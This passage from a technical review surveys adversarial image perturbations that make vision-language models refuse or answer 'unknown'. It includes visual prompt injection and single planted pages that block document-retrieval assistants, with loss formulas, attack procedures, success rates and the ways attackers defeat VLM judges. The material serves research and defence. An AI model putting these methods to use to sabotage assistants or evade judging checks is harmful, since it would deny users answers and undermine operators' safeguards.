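| Token-by-token method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, adapted | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| MLLM-Refusal | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MLLM-Refusal with exact gradient values (PGD) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The adapted jailbreak method uses no surrogate questions and almost never produced a refusal. This is good evidence that the attacker has to compute the image together with some questions, even if they aren't the ones users will ask. The PGD variant did slightly better than the standard method, but with only 100 pairs, a gap of three points is too small to rank the two. The PGD variant also took about a third longer with similar or general questions.

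These rates are much higher than the 0.45 that Luo and colleagues obtained for "I cannot answer", but the comparison doesn't show whether a full apology is easier to force than a short phrase, because the two studies used different models and prompts. Shao and colleagues also counted any refusal instead of requiring an exact match.

### Questions that have nothing to do with the picture

A user may ask about a photograph and then change the subject in the same conversation, while the photograph remains part of the model's input. To imitate this, Shao and colleagues paired the altered images with text questions from CommonsenseQA, a dataset of everyday reasoning questions such as "What is a likely consequence of ignorance of rules?"

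With general surrogate questions, the models still refused 86 per cent of these unrelated questions on average, compared with 88 per cent of questions about the image. This is a demanding test of the attack because the general surrogates, unlike the unrelated questions, are all about a picture.

The altered image seems to act more like an instruction to apologise than like an unreadable picture, because a model that merely couldn't read the picture could still answer a question about ignoring rules. In their 2026 paper, Shao and colleagues therefore describe the perturbation as a visual prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction to the model inside an image.

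### Are faces easier to protect or attack?

The refusal rates also varied with the kind of picture. These are the 2024 averages over the four models, with general surrogate questions:

| Images from | Questions about the image | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GQA | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| CelebA | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| TextVQA | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Shao and colleagues suspect that faces are more likely to trigger refusals because developers treat them as sensitive when training models to refuse unsafe prompts. If so, the perturbation only has to strengthen a tendency the model already has.

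But the CelebA questions are also unusual. CelebA comes without questions, so Shao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten that people might ask about someone's private information. They include "Who is this person?", "How much money does this person make?" and "What is this person's sexual orientation?" A model might refuse some of these without any attack. The 2024 paper reports the refusal rate for unaltered images only for LLaVA-1.5 on VQA v2, where it was zero, so we don't know how many of the CelebA refusals the perturbation caused.

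Other research suggests the missing baseline could matter. *Is Your Multimodal Language Model Oversensitive to Safe Queries?* reports that advanced VLMs sometimes reject harmless questions when they are accompanied by certain kinds of unperturbed images. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compared refusals of harmless text prompts with and without a blank image attached. The blank image made no difference to neutral prompts but greatly increased refusals of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A zero refusal rate on everyday VQA v2 questions is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would refuse questions about income or sexual orientation.

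The unrelated questions came from the same dataset whichever picture accompanied them, and CelebA still had the highest average, so sensitive questions can't be the whole explanation. However, its lead over GQA is only three points, and CelebA pictures differ from the others in more than sensitivity. Most show a single, centred face, which may be easier to perturb than a busy street or a page of text.

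The 2026 results weaken the case further, because the paper's tables contradict its claim that every model refused most often on CelebA. With general surrogate questions, Phi-4-multimodal refused 81 per cent of the CelebA questions and 87 per cent of the VQA v2 questions. InstructBLIP refused less often on CelebA than on any other dataset.

### When more effort lowers the refusal rate

Shao and colleagues varied the attack's settings one at a time on LLaVA-1.5 with VQA v2. Some changes that look like improvements made the image less effective.

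When the attacker optimises the image on the exact question the user will ask, the refusal rate rises and then levels off after about 1,000 iterations. With similar or general questions, it starts to fall after 1,500. Shao and colleagues attribute this fall to overfitting, in which the image becomes so closely adapted to the surrogate questions that it works less well on the questions users really ask. An exact surrogate can't cause this problem because it is the same as the user's question.

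Similarly, the refusal rate was highest at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and lower at both 4/255 and the larger budgets tested. Shao and colleagues again blame overfitting for the drop at larger budgets. This is plausible, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best available image can't be worse on the surrogate questions. But the step size may also have contributed, because a value that works well at 8/255 may not suit a larger budget.

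Luo and colleagues found no such fall when they gave CroPA a larger budget. Altering the prompts during optimisation may protect against overfitting, but this is a guess because the two studies used different models and target texts.

Increasing the number of general surrogate questions from 20 to 40 raised the refusal rate slightly, from about 0.86 to about 0.88, and adding more had no further effect. Drawing at least three questions per iteration instead of one raised the rate from 0.82 to about 0.86. Changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, made little difference, with rates between 0.86 and 0.89.

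The content of the surrogate questions may matter more than their number. Bai and colleagues used Multi-P to make BLIP-2 answer "Unknown", optimising the image only on questions that invade privacy. The image succeeded on 84 per cent of such questions, but 82 per cent of the replies to general questions stayed nearly the same. An image optimised on a narrow set of surrogates can therefore leave the model answering many other questions. Shao and colleagues used general questions about objects, colours, text and events, which may help explain why their images worked so widely.

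Long conversations also weaken the attack. Shao and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 an altered image and then asked the same question over several rounds, keeping the earlier questions and replies in the model's input. With exact or similar surrogates, the refusal rate fell by less than 5 per cent. With general surrogates, it fell from 88 to about 70 per cent. This is a little surprising, because earlier refusals might be expected to encourage later ones. The image may have worked less well in later rounds because the attacker optimised it only for the first question of a conversation, when the input contained no earlier questions or replies. Real users rarely repeat one question, and the test doesn't show what happens when they ask different ones.

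### The same method in the hands of the photograph's owner

Shao and colleagues call the method ImageProtector in their 2026 paper on protecting photographs. Their surrogate questions stand for what a snooper might ask, such as "Where was this photo taken?" The ten questions about CelebA faces, which counted as safe prompts in 2024, are now examples of the questions a photo's owner wants to block.

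The owner doesn't need locality and wants every model to refuse. The ten refusal sentences are the same as in 2024. Shao and colleagues say they chose refusals because they make sense as replies to many questions and match how current models already behave. They add that any other text would fit the formula, but they don't compare refusals with an unrelated text of the same length, so it is unclear whether a model's safety training makes the attack easier.

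The 2026 paper reports the following refusal rates, averaged over the four datasets. The last column also uses general surrogate questions.

| Model | Exact | Similar | General | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
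| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The figures for the first four models match those from 2024 exactly, so they do not count as a replication. The new evidence comes from two 2025 models, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the owner knows the exact question, both refuse almost every time, more often than any of the older models. Newer training has evidently not made the attack harder in this setting.

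The newer models' refusal rates fall more steeply, however, when the owner has to rely on general questions. The drop is 17 points for Phi-4-multimodal and 16 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 5 for LLaVA-1.5. Images computed on the newer models seem to work less well on unfamiliar questions. Relying on general questions is the more realistic case, since the owner won't know a snooper's question in advance.

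MiniGPT-4 instead has a higher rate for general questions than for exact ones. Shao and colleagues tuned the step size and iteration count separately for each type of question, so the difference may be due more to these settings than to the questions.

InstructBLIP is among the hardest models to make refuse general questions. Shao and colleagues attribute this to its Q-Former, the largest alignment module in the tests at 186 million parameters, which they think extracts more robust information from an altered image. Size is a less convincing explanation given the results for newer models. Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have alignment modules of only 40 and 45 million parameters, yet their refusal rates with general questions are nearly as low.

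For InstructBLIP, how the Q-Former works may matter more than its size. Its output depends on the question, so the language model receives different vectors for each question. An attacker who knows the question can optimise for the vectors it produces, and InstructBLIP's rate of 0.93 with exact questions is close to the average. If the attacker doesn't know the question, they have to find one perturbation that works for many sets of vectors. This would explain the drop to 0.81, though not the similar drop in the two newer models.

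## Can one planted page stop a document assistant from answering?

In the attacks described so far, the user supplies the altered image along with the question. A document assistant instead chooses the images itself after the user types a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The version discussed here stores a picture of every page in a document collection, which preserves charts and tables that text extraction often loses. An embedding model turns the question and each page into vectors in a shared space. The retriever ranks the pages by how similar their vectors are to the question's, and a VLM writes an answer from the top page or the top few.

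An attacker who plants an altered page in the collection therefore needs the retriever to select that page for every question, and the VLM to decline to answer once it has the page. To be selected, the planted page has to score higher than the other pages, including the one that contains the answer. Suppose an employee asks how many days of leave she gets, and the leave policy has a similarity of 0.70 to her question. If the assistant retrieves only one page, a planted page with a similarity of 0.65 doesn't reach the VLM, even if it would reliably have caused a refusal.

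### Blocker documents in text-only systems

Researchers first forced non-answers through retrieval in systems that store text. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) planted a single "blocker" document for each question they wanted to suppress. The first half of each blocker was a copy of its question, which made the document similar enough to the user's query to be retrieved more than 97 per cent of the time.

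The second half is a string of 50 tokens that makes the language model decline to answer. The attacker replaces one token at a time, asks the system the question, and keeps the replacement that brings the reply closest to a chosen refusal, such as "I don't know. The context does not provide enough information". This requires many queries but no access to the models. The blockers stopped the system from answering between 28 and 73 per cent of the questions it had previously answered, depending on the models, the dataset and the refusal, even though it retrieved five documents each time.

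Copying the question also limits the attack. Shafran and colleagues found that the system never retrieved a blocker for any question except the one copied into it. The blockers worked poorly on other language models, with success rates of at most 19 per cent among the six main models.

Later text-only work has reduced both limits. *UniC-RAG* (2025) targets many questions at once, and one of its goals is the same "I don't know" reply. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) exploits similarities in different models' safety training so that an attack that blocks one model can also block others. In a test where the system also had all the documents needed for a correct answer, its attack succeeded on 53 to 78 per cent of questions across nine models, compared with 10 to 50 per cent for the 2024 method. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) aims for fluent replies that contain no useful information,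 which a filter for refusal phrases would miss.

### One loss for retrieval and one for the reply

Shereen and colleagues applied the idea to page images in 2025 and published a revised version in 2026. They call an attack "targeted" if it affects chosen questions and "universal" if it affects all of them. In both, the attacker picks the reply in advance. The universal attack uses the sentence already mentioned, "I will not reply to you!"

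The attacker starts with an ordinary page and a set of surrogate questions. For the universal attack, the retrieval loss is:

L_R = − Σᵢ S( E(qᵢ), E(I′) )

Here I′ is the altered page, qᵢ is a question, E is the embedding model and S is the similarity between two vectors. The minus sign means that the loss falls as the page becomes more similar to the questions. The generation loss is:

L_G = Σᵢ CE( G(qᵢ, C ∪ I′), a )

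G is the VLM, a is the refusal sentence and CE is the cross-entropy loss used in MLLM-Refusal. C stands for other pages that the system might retrieve at the same time, which the attacker draws at random from a similar collection. It is empty if the system retrieves only one page. The attacker then minimises a weighted sum:

L = λ_R L_R + λ_G L_G

Shereen and colleagues gave the retrieval loss twice the weight of the generation loss. Each update moves the pixels one step using the gradient of the weighted sum, so a single perturbation has to serve both aims. They took 250 steps with eight questions per step. The printed update formula adds each step instead of subtracting it, and limits the size of each step instead of the total change. These are probably mistakes, since the text describes a loss to be minimised and a maximum perturbation of 8/255.

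An attack on chosen questions needs two terms that the universal attack does not. One makes the page less similar to all other questions, and the other preserves the correct answers to them.

### Which systems stopped answering?

Shereen and colleagues tested the attack on two public collections. One has 1,000 pages and 100 questions about artificial intelligence, and the other has 1,538 pages and 52 questions about restaurant companies' sustainability reports. In each attack, they added one altered page to the collection. They used 80 per cent of the questions to compute that page and the rest to test it, so the test sets are small, at about 20 and 10 questions. They repeated each attack with five different starting pages.

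The experiments combined three embedding models with three small VLMs of 2 to 4 billion parameters. ColPali and GME are newer embedding models trained to find documents, while CLIP-L is older and widely used but had no such training. Unless stated otherwise, the system retrieved only the top-ranked page.

The table gives the results for the first collection. The last column shows how close the VLM's reply is in meaning to the refusal sentence when the model receives the altered page directly, without retrieval. A score of 1 means the reply matches the sentence word for word, and ordinary replies score about 0.

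| Embedding model | VLM | Altered page ranked first | Altered page in top five | Similarity of reply to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | InternVL3-2B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| CLIP-L | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CLIP-L | SmolVLM | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ColPali | InternVL3-2B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| ColPali | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| ColPali | SmolVLM | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
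| GME | InternVL3-2B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| GME | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| GME | SmolVLM | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

With CLIP-L, one page stopped the assistant from answering nearly every question. With ColPali and GME, the attack failed because the retriever never passed the page to the VLMs, which would mostly have refused to answer if they had received it. The attack was clearly weak at causing refusals only with ColPali and InternVL3-2B, possibly because ColPali was hard to fool and the attacker had to use more of the perturbation on it.

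The second collection shows the same division. CLIP-L ranked the altered page first for 71 to 73 per cent of questions, ColPali for 4 or 5 per cent and GME for none.

The vulnerable systems were also the least accurate. Before the attack, CLIP-L ranked the correct page first for 21 per cent of questions in the first collection, compared with 67 per cent for ColPali and 58 per cent for GME. An operator who chose a retriever for its accuracy on documents would therefore have avoided CLIP-L, the one the attack defeats.

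### Why ColPali and GME resisted

Shereen and colleagues suggest that the explanation is how the models arrange their vectors. CLIP-L puts questions in one region of the space and images in another. An attacker who moves a page's vector into the questions' region brings it closer to every question than any ordinary page is. ColPali and GME mix questions and pages together, so there may be no single point close to every question. The evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances.

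ColPali also scores pages differently. It produces many vectors for each question and page, matches each question vector with the most similar page vector, and adds up the similarity scores. When Shereen and colleagues replaced this best match with an average, ColPali ranked the altered page first for 25 per cent of questions instead of none. The scoring rule therefore accounts for some of the resistance. But GME resisted too, and it uses one vector per page, as CLIP-L does.

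Both models are vulnerable to attacks with a narrower aim. The next table shows how often the altered page ranked first in the first collection when the attacker had full access to the models.

| Questions attacked | CLIP-L | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 |
| Five on a related topic | 0.80–0.88 | 0.12–0.20 | 0.20–0.24 |
| All | 0.90–0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The attack on five questions and the universal attack target the same refusal sentence. A saboteur might therefore be able to block part of a topic in a modern system without being able to shut the system down. The rows are not fully comparable, because the attacker knew the questions in the first two rows but not in the last.

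An altered page can also be retrieved for many questions more easily if it doesn't have to look normal. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studied only retrieval and often did little to preserve the page's appearance. One altered page reached the top ten for about 42 per cent of unseen questions on DSE, another retriever built on a VLM. This is a much looser test than ranking first with a budget of 8/255, but it suggests that the resistance of newer retrievers depends partly on how tightly the attacker is limited.

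### What happens without access to the models

Shereen and colleagues also tested attackers who don't know which models the assistant uses. Such an attacker can compute the page on other models, compute it on a whole set of candidate models at once, or ask an image generator (GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash) to draw a suitable page. These are the results for the universal attack on the first collection:

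| How the attacker made the page | Altered page ranked first | Similarity of reply to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| On a set of models that includes the right ones, CLIP-L assistant | 0.07 | 0.09–0.88 |
| On a set of models that includes the right ones, ColPali or GME assistant | 0.00 | 0.07–0.90 |
| On the right embedding model but the wrong VLM | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| On the right VLM but the wrong embedding model | 0.00 | 0.91 |
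| On the wrong models only | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| With an image generator | 0.00 | 0.01 |

An attacker who gets one of the two models wrong fails completely, even though the half of the attack aimed at the other model still works. The 0.32 is an average over the three embedding models. We would expect that average if CLIP-L still ranked the page first almost every time and the other two never did.

Optimizing the perturbation against a larger set of models that includes the targets helps surprisingly little. When it was optimized against three embedding models and three VLMs, it reliably forced the refusal only on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A budget of 8/255 may be too small for one perturbation to work on all six models.

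Image generators did much better when the attacker targeted a single question. Gemini's pages then ranked first in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, which Shereen and colleagues attribute to the text drawn on them. This approach resembles the blocker documents and has the same limit, because no short text is similar to every question a user might ask.

### Can the operator defend the assistant?

Shereen and colleagues tried three defences against the attacker with full access. The first was to retrieve five pages instead of one, so that the VLM also received four ordinary pages. They tested this only with SmolVLM. On a CLIP-L assistant, the similarity of the reply to the refusal fell from 0.93 to −0.02, so the attack no longer worked. The attacker had computed the page to work alone, and the extra pages changed the context.

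An attacker who expects the assistant to retrieve five pages can include other pages in the optimisation. The similarity then recovered to 0.54 on average with CLIP-L, and to 1.00 in the best run, but stayed near zero with ColPali and GME. Shereen and colleagues conclude that retrieving more pages doesn't guarantee protection. It still roughly halved the effect of an attack designed to overcome it. In the same test, the ColPali assistant scores 0.98 with a single retrieved page, which is hard to believe because the main results show that ColPali never ranked the altered page first.

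The second defence uses a VLM as a judge. It checks whether the retrieved page is relevant to the question, whether the answer agrees with the page, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. The table shows the share of attacked replies that passed, with the range over the three checks.

| Judge | Attack ignores the judge | Attack optimised against other judges | Attack optimised against this judge |
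|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99–1.00 |
| SmolVLM | 0.05–0.49 | 0.06–0.51 | 0.99–1.00 |

An attacker who knows the judge can add a term for it to the loss and get nearly every attack past it. Shereen and colleagues conclude from this that judges don't make the system more robust. Their figures support that conclusion only for attackers who know the judge, because InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B caught almost every attack that wasn't optimised against them. An operator would therefore gain some protection by keeping the choice of judge secret. It is also unclear how the altered page could influence the third check, because its published prompt contains only the question and the answer.

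A judge can keep a false answer from reaching the user, but catching a refusal still leaves the user without an answer. To provide one, the operator would also have to remove the suspicious page and retrieve again.

The third defence had a language model rephrase each question before retrieval, which made almost no difference to the universal attack. CLIP-L still ranked the page first for 93 to 96 per cent of questions, and the VLMs still produced the refusal. This is unsurprising, because the attacker had designed the page without knowing how the questions would be worded.

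Shereen and colleagues acknowledge that another type of defence could easily detect a single planted page. With this defence, the system answers from each retrieved page separately and then combines the answers, so the answers from the other pages outweigh a single refusal. This process takes longer and may make the answers to ordinary questions worse.

### Collections that pair images with captions

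Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-PoisonRAG*, attacked a different kind of collection, in which each entry is an image with a caption. The system they attacked has an extra stage, called a reranker, which asks a VLM whether each of the five best matches is relevant to the question and keeps the entries with the highest probability of "Yes". The attacker's loss therefore has three terms, one each for retrieval, "Yes" from the reranker and "sorry" as the final answer. The attacker's image starts as random noise and does not have to look like an ordinary picture.

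When an attacker had full access to a system that used CLIP for retrieval and no reranker, one planted entry reduced accuracy on the MultimodalQA dataset from 59.2 to 9.6 per cent for LLaVA and from 56.0 to 1.6 per cent for Qwen-VL-Chat. On WebQA, accuracy fell below 1 per cent for both models. With reranking by image and caption, accuracy under attack on MultimodalQA was higher, at 18.4 per cent for LLaVA and 12.8 per cent for Qwen-VL-Chat, even though the attacker had optimised against the reranker. The abstract's claim of 0 per cent accuracy matches only one of the twelve settings with full access.

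Ha and colleagues optimised the image over all the questions in each task and set none aside for testing, so their results show that one entry can block a large set of known questions, up to 1,261 in WebQA, but don't show that it works on unseen ones. The results also support the account of CLIP's weakness, because the attack was designed around the same gap between the regions for questions and images.

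Other attacks on multimodal retrieval from 2026 plant false answers instead. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses an altered image to get an entry retrieved and the entry's text to mislead the VLM. Removing either part restored much of the system's performance, so this attack also depends on both retrieval and generation. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs no access to the models because it edits what a picture shows, such as the colour of an object. Its success rate fell only from 70.6 to 63.1 per cent when the system retrieved three images instead of one. But each image targets a single question and has to look like evidence for a particular wrong answer. It is not obvious what a picture would have to show to make a refusal seem like the right answer to every question.

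## How does forcing a non-answer differ from forcing a wrong answer?

An attacker who wants false answers about a photograph optimizes a different loss from one who wants no answers. The choice affects how much of the picture's content still reaches the user and how much harm the reply can do.

### Three aims in formulas

An attacker who wants the same non-answer to every question minimises the summed loss already described for Multi-P:

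min over δ of Σᵢ L( f(x + δ, qᵢ), T )

For a chosen wrong answer a′ to a single question, one term is enough:

min over δ of L( f(x + δ, q), a′ )

An attacker who will accept any change starts from the model's replies to the clean image and pushes away from them:

max over δ of Σᵢ L( f(x + δ, qᵢ), f(x, qᵢ) )

The first formula uses the same target T for every question, which doesn't work for plausible wrong answers because they depend on the question. "No" is a believable wrong answer to "Can you see a bus in the image?" but makes no sense as a reply to "What is the woman holding?" For the three questions about the street photograph, the attacker would have to choose "No", "7" and "A suitcase" separately. If the user then asks a question the attacker didn't foresee, such as "What colour is the bus?", the model may reply "Red" and contradict its earlier answer that there is no bus.

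"Unknown" avoids this problem because it is a possible reply to almost any question, so the image only has to make the model ignore the question. To produce plausible wrong answers, the image has to corrupt what the model extracts from the picture without disrupting how it interprets the question.

An attack can produce consistent wrong answers by targeting another image instead of a text. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, altered images until the vision encoder's output resembled its output for a different image. In their example, the model described a tank as an ambulance. In principle, the model would answer any question as if the picture showed an ambulance, but they tested only one-sentence descriptions.

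| Aim | What the attacker chooses in advance | Likely reply to an unforeseen question |
|---|---|---|
| The same non-answer every time | One text | The same non-answer |
| Chosen wrong answers | One answer per question | Unpredictable, possibly correct |
| Answers about another picture | One target picture | An answer that fits the other picture |
| Any change of reply | Nothing | Unpredictable, often wrong |

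Making a model describe a chosen picture is harder than just changing its description of the original. Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with random target images and asked a second language model to judge whether the descriptions matched. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the attack succeeded on 2 per cent of pairs for Phi-3.5-Vision and 41 per cent for Granite-Vision, the most vulnerable of the four models. When they only pushed the encoder's output away from the original, the description changed in at least 93 per cent of cases on every model.

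They conclude that disrupting a description is fundamentally easier than steering it. Their figures support this when the target is a picture, but a fixed text can be easier to force than their conclusion suggests. In the results reported above, Luo and colleagues had a higher success rate on general questions with "unknown" than with the untargeted attack, though possibly on different models. The untargeted figures from Zini and colleagues may include some non-answers, such as "I can't see the image".

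### QAVA and the features behind the answers

Zhang and colleagues designed QAVA to cause wrong answers to questions the attacker has never seen. The attack doesn't use the language model at all. It targets the 32 vectors that InstructBLIP's Q-Former extracts from the image, and works as follows:

1. The attacker draws some questions at random from the VQA v2 validation set. They needn't have anything to do with the image.
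2. For each question, the attacker runs the encoder and the Q-Former on the clean image and records the resulting vectors.
3. The attacker adds a little random noise to the image and computes the vectors again.
4. The attacker moves the pixels one step in the direction that increases the difference between the two sets of vectors, then repeats the process within the budget.

The objective is the mean squared difference, averaged over N questions:

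max over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ mean( (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)² )

Here zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the Q-Former's outputs for question qᵢ with the clean and the perturbed image. The noise in step 3 is necessary because the difference is zero for the clean image. Zero is the lowest possible difference, so the gradient there is also zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow.

Zhang and colleagues tested 32 images with 50 questions each. The table gives VQA scores for InstructBLIP with the language model Vicuna-7B, under an attack budget of 8/255. The "end-to-end" attack is the usual untargeted attack, which computes its loss from the language model's reply. "Other" covers questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number.

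| Attack | Questions used to compute the image | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.00 | 94.29 | 69.68 | 66.98 |
| End-to-end | 25 random | 54.53 | 80.79 | 54.26 | 33.65 |
| End-to-end | The 50 test questions | 42.41 | 71.13 | 50.59 | 17.56 |
| QAVA | 1 random | 45.70 | 75.60 | 46.29 | 21.70 |
| QAVA | 10 random | 44.85 | 73.83 | 43.25 | 22.11 |
| QAVA | The 50 test questions | 44.41 | 73.75 | 43.96 | 21.12 |

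With ten random questions, QAVA does almost as much damage as an end-to-end attack that has access to every test question. Even with one random question, it does nearly as much. When the end-to-end attack uses random questions, its effect depends much more on how many it has. The attacked model scores 62.81 with one question and 54.53 with 25.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain why unrelated questions work. The single-question results suggest that a perturbation that disrupts the Q-Former's output for one question also disrupts it for most others. QAVA doesn't always do better than the end-to-end attack. On two of the four versions of BLIP-2 they tested, the end-to-end attack with 25 random questions lowered the score further than QAVA with ten.

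QAVA also takes about 95 per cent less time and 80 per cent less graphics memory than the end-to-end attack. With ten questions, it took 387 seconds and 6.30 gigabytes, while the end-to-end attack on all 50 test questions took 7,788 seconds and 32.62 gigabytes. Part of the time saving comes from using fewer questions, but QAVA is also about four times as fast per question.

The yes/no scores show most clearly how QAVA differs from an attack that forces a non-answer. A model that always replied "unknown" would score about zero on these questions, but under QAVA the model still scores 73.83. It would score roughly the same if it answered 54 per cent of them as well as before and guessed at random on the rest. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 lowers the score only to 67.67.

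The 2024 tests by Shao and colleagues show the same contrast in accuracy on LLaVA-1.5. Their refusal images reduced accuracy on VQA v2 from 0.92 to about 0.03. The adapted jailbreak method, which caused refusals only 2 per cent of the time, reduced it to 0.48. About half the replies under the jailbreak method were therefore wrong answers, and the user would have had no obvious sign of which ones were wrong.

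One of QAVA's results is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant that penalises the total size of the perturbation instead of capping the change to each pixel. On InstructBLIP with another language model, FlanT5-XL, it reduced the overall score from 74.54 to 10.62 and the yes/no score from 91.31 to 18.41. That yes/no score is worse than random guessing, so either the model usually gave the opposite answer, or many of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no". Zhang and colleagues don't report which, and QAVA's loss would reward both because it measures only how far the vectors have moved.

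### Attacking the encoder or the choice of the next word

QAVA requires access to the alignment module, whereas *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs only the vision encoder. The encoder it attacks, a version of CLIP, produces one vector for each small patch of the image and a single vector that summarises the whole. The language model in a VLM typically receives the patch vectors, so *VEAttack* perturbs the image to reduce the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed patch vectors. Earlier attacks on such encoders often targeted the summary vector.

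They tested this on OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. With a budget of 4/255, the average results were:

| Task | Clean images | VEAttack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 104.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Questions about text in a picture (TextVQA) | 33.3 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions (VQA v2) | 66.2 | 36.3 | 45.2% |

The caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people, and the other two rows are accuracies in per cent. Mei and colleagues suggest that VQA performance drops less because the model attends more to the question and less to the image than it does when captioning. They found small differences in the attention values that fit this explanation. Guessing may also contribute, since a model can often get a yes/no question right by chance but is very unlikely to guess the words on a sign.

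Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, target the model's choice of its next token. They adjust the image to make that choice as uncertain as possible, using Shannon entropy as the measure:

H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The attack maximises the entropy of the token probabilities, averaged over several models and counting only each model's 50 most likely tokens. The entropy is 0.20 if a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and "No" 0.05, and 3.91 if all 50 tokens are equally likely.

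The test used a screenshot of a web page and four models, two from the Qwen family and two from LLaVA. When each pixel could take any value, the best setting raised entropy to about five times the baseline on average. At a budget of 0.01, where the change is hardly visible, the best average was 2.3 times the baseline. A patch covering about 9 per cent of a larger screenshot reached 3.05 times. These figures come from the single prompt "Describe this image", so they don't show whether the effect holds for other questions.

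Hoscilowicz and Janicki observed five kinds of failure. Some replies described objects that weren't there, some got the general subject right but the details wrong, some switched to another language, and some broke down into repetition. In the fifth kind, which they call "blindness", the model outputs a claim that it can't view the image. In the patch test, Qwen2.5-VL replied that it couldn't see any image, and Qwen3-VL replied with an apology that it couldn't assist with the request. A non-answer can therefore occur even when the loss contains no target text.

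Unlike confusion, a forced "unknown" has low entropy. If an image gives the token "unknown" a probability of 0.99, the entropy is close to zero. Although the reply expresses doubt, the model gives "unknown" at least as high a probability as it gave "Yes" in the example above.

### Is the model abstaining or only producing the words?

When a model declines a question in normal use, an input such as a blurred picture or a harmful request has presumably produced an internal state that leads it to decline. A perturbed image might produce the same state, or it might make the words "unknown" or "I'm sorry" likely in some other way.

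For "unknown", most of the evidence suggests that the text in the loss produces the abstention, rather than a lack of usable visual information. The loss specifies only a sequence of tokens, and Luo and colleagues could force "metaphor" more easily than "not sure". Damaging the visual information doesn't usually make these models decline. The jailbreak images that halved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy caused almost no refusals, and in another test QAVA lowered the score on unanswerable questions, where abstaining would have been correct. The "blindness" that Hoscilowicz and Janicki observed is an exception, but they report it from individual examples of conspicuous noise.

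The cause of refusals is less settled. The models that Shao and colleagues attacked also refused most questions unrelated to the picture, so a lack of visual information can't be the whole reason. Safety refusals remain possible, since they could apply to any request. The higher refusal rates on faces would fit that explanation but, for the reasons given earlier, are weak evidence.

Interpretability research offers a way to investigate this. Researchers record a model's internal activations when it should refuse and when it should comply, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a "refusal direction", r. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to test it in text-only models. If h is an activation and r has length 1, the researcher can push the model towards refusal or remove the direction:

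h′ = h + α r

h′ = h − (h · r) r

Here α sets the strength of the push. Multimodal models also have refusal directions, and *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) found that those computed from different types of input were very similar in three models, especially at the final layer. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), the fact that an input is an image may add a component that points towards refusal, causing a model to refuse safe inputs. An attacker's perturbation could exploit the same weakness, though this is an inference from work on a different problem.

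Models wrongly refuse some harmless requests even without an attack. For text-only models, *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish harmless from malicious prompts by the models' activations. The classifiers scored wrongly refused prompts much like malicious ones. If a refusal image works through safety training, such a classifier should label a question about an umbrella as malicious when the image accompanies it.

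Abstaining for lack of evidence may involve a different direction. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) derives one from harmless questions that a picture can't answer, and keeps it separate from safety refusal. *From Knowing to Abstaining* defines a score for how answerable a question appears to the model internally:

s = (h − c) · d / σ

The direction d runs from the average activation for unanswerable questions to the average for answerable ones, c is the midpoint between them, and σ sets the scale. A positive score means the activation lies on the answerable side. As noted in the introduction, the models in that study often answered questions they could identify as unanswerable. A model's reply can therefore differ from what its internal signals indicate, and an attack might cause the opposite mismatch, where the score is positive but the model replies "unknown".

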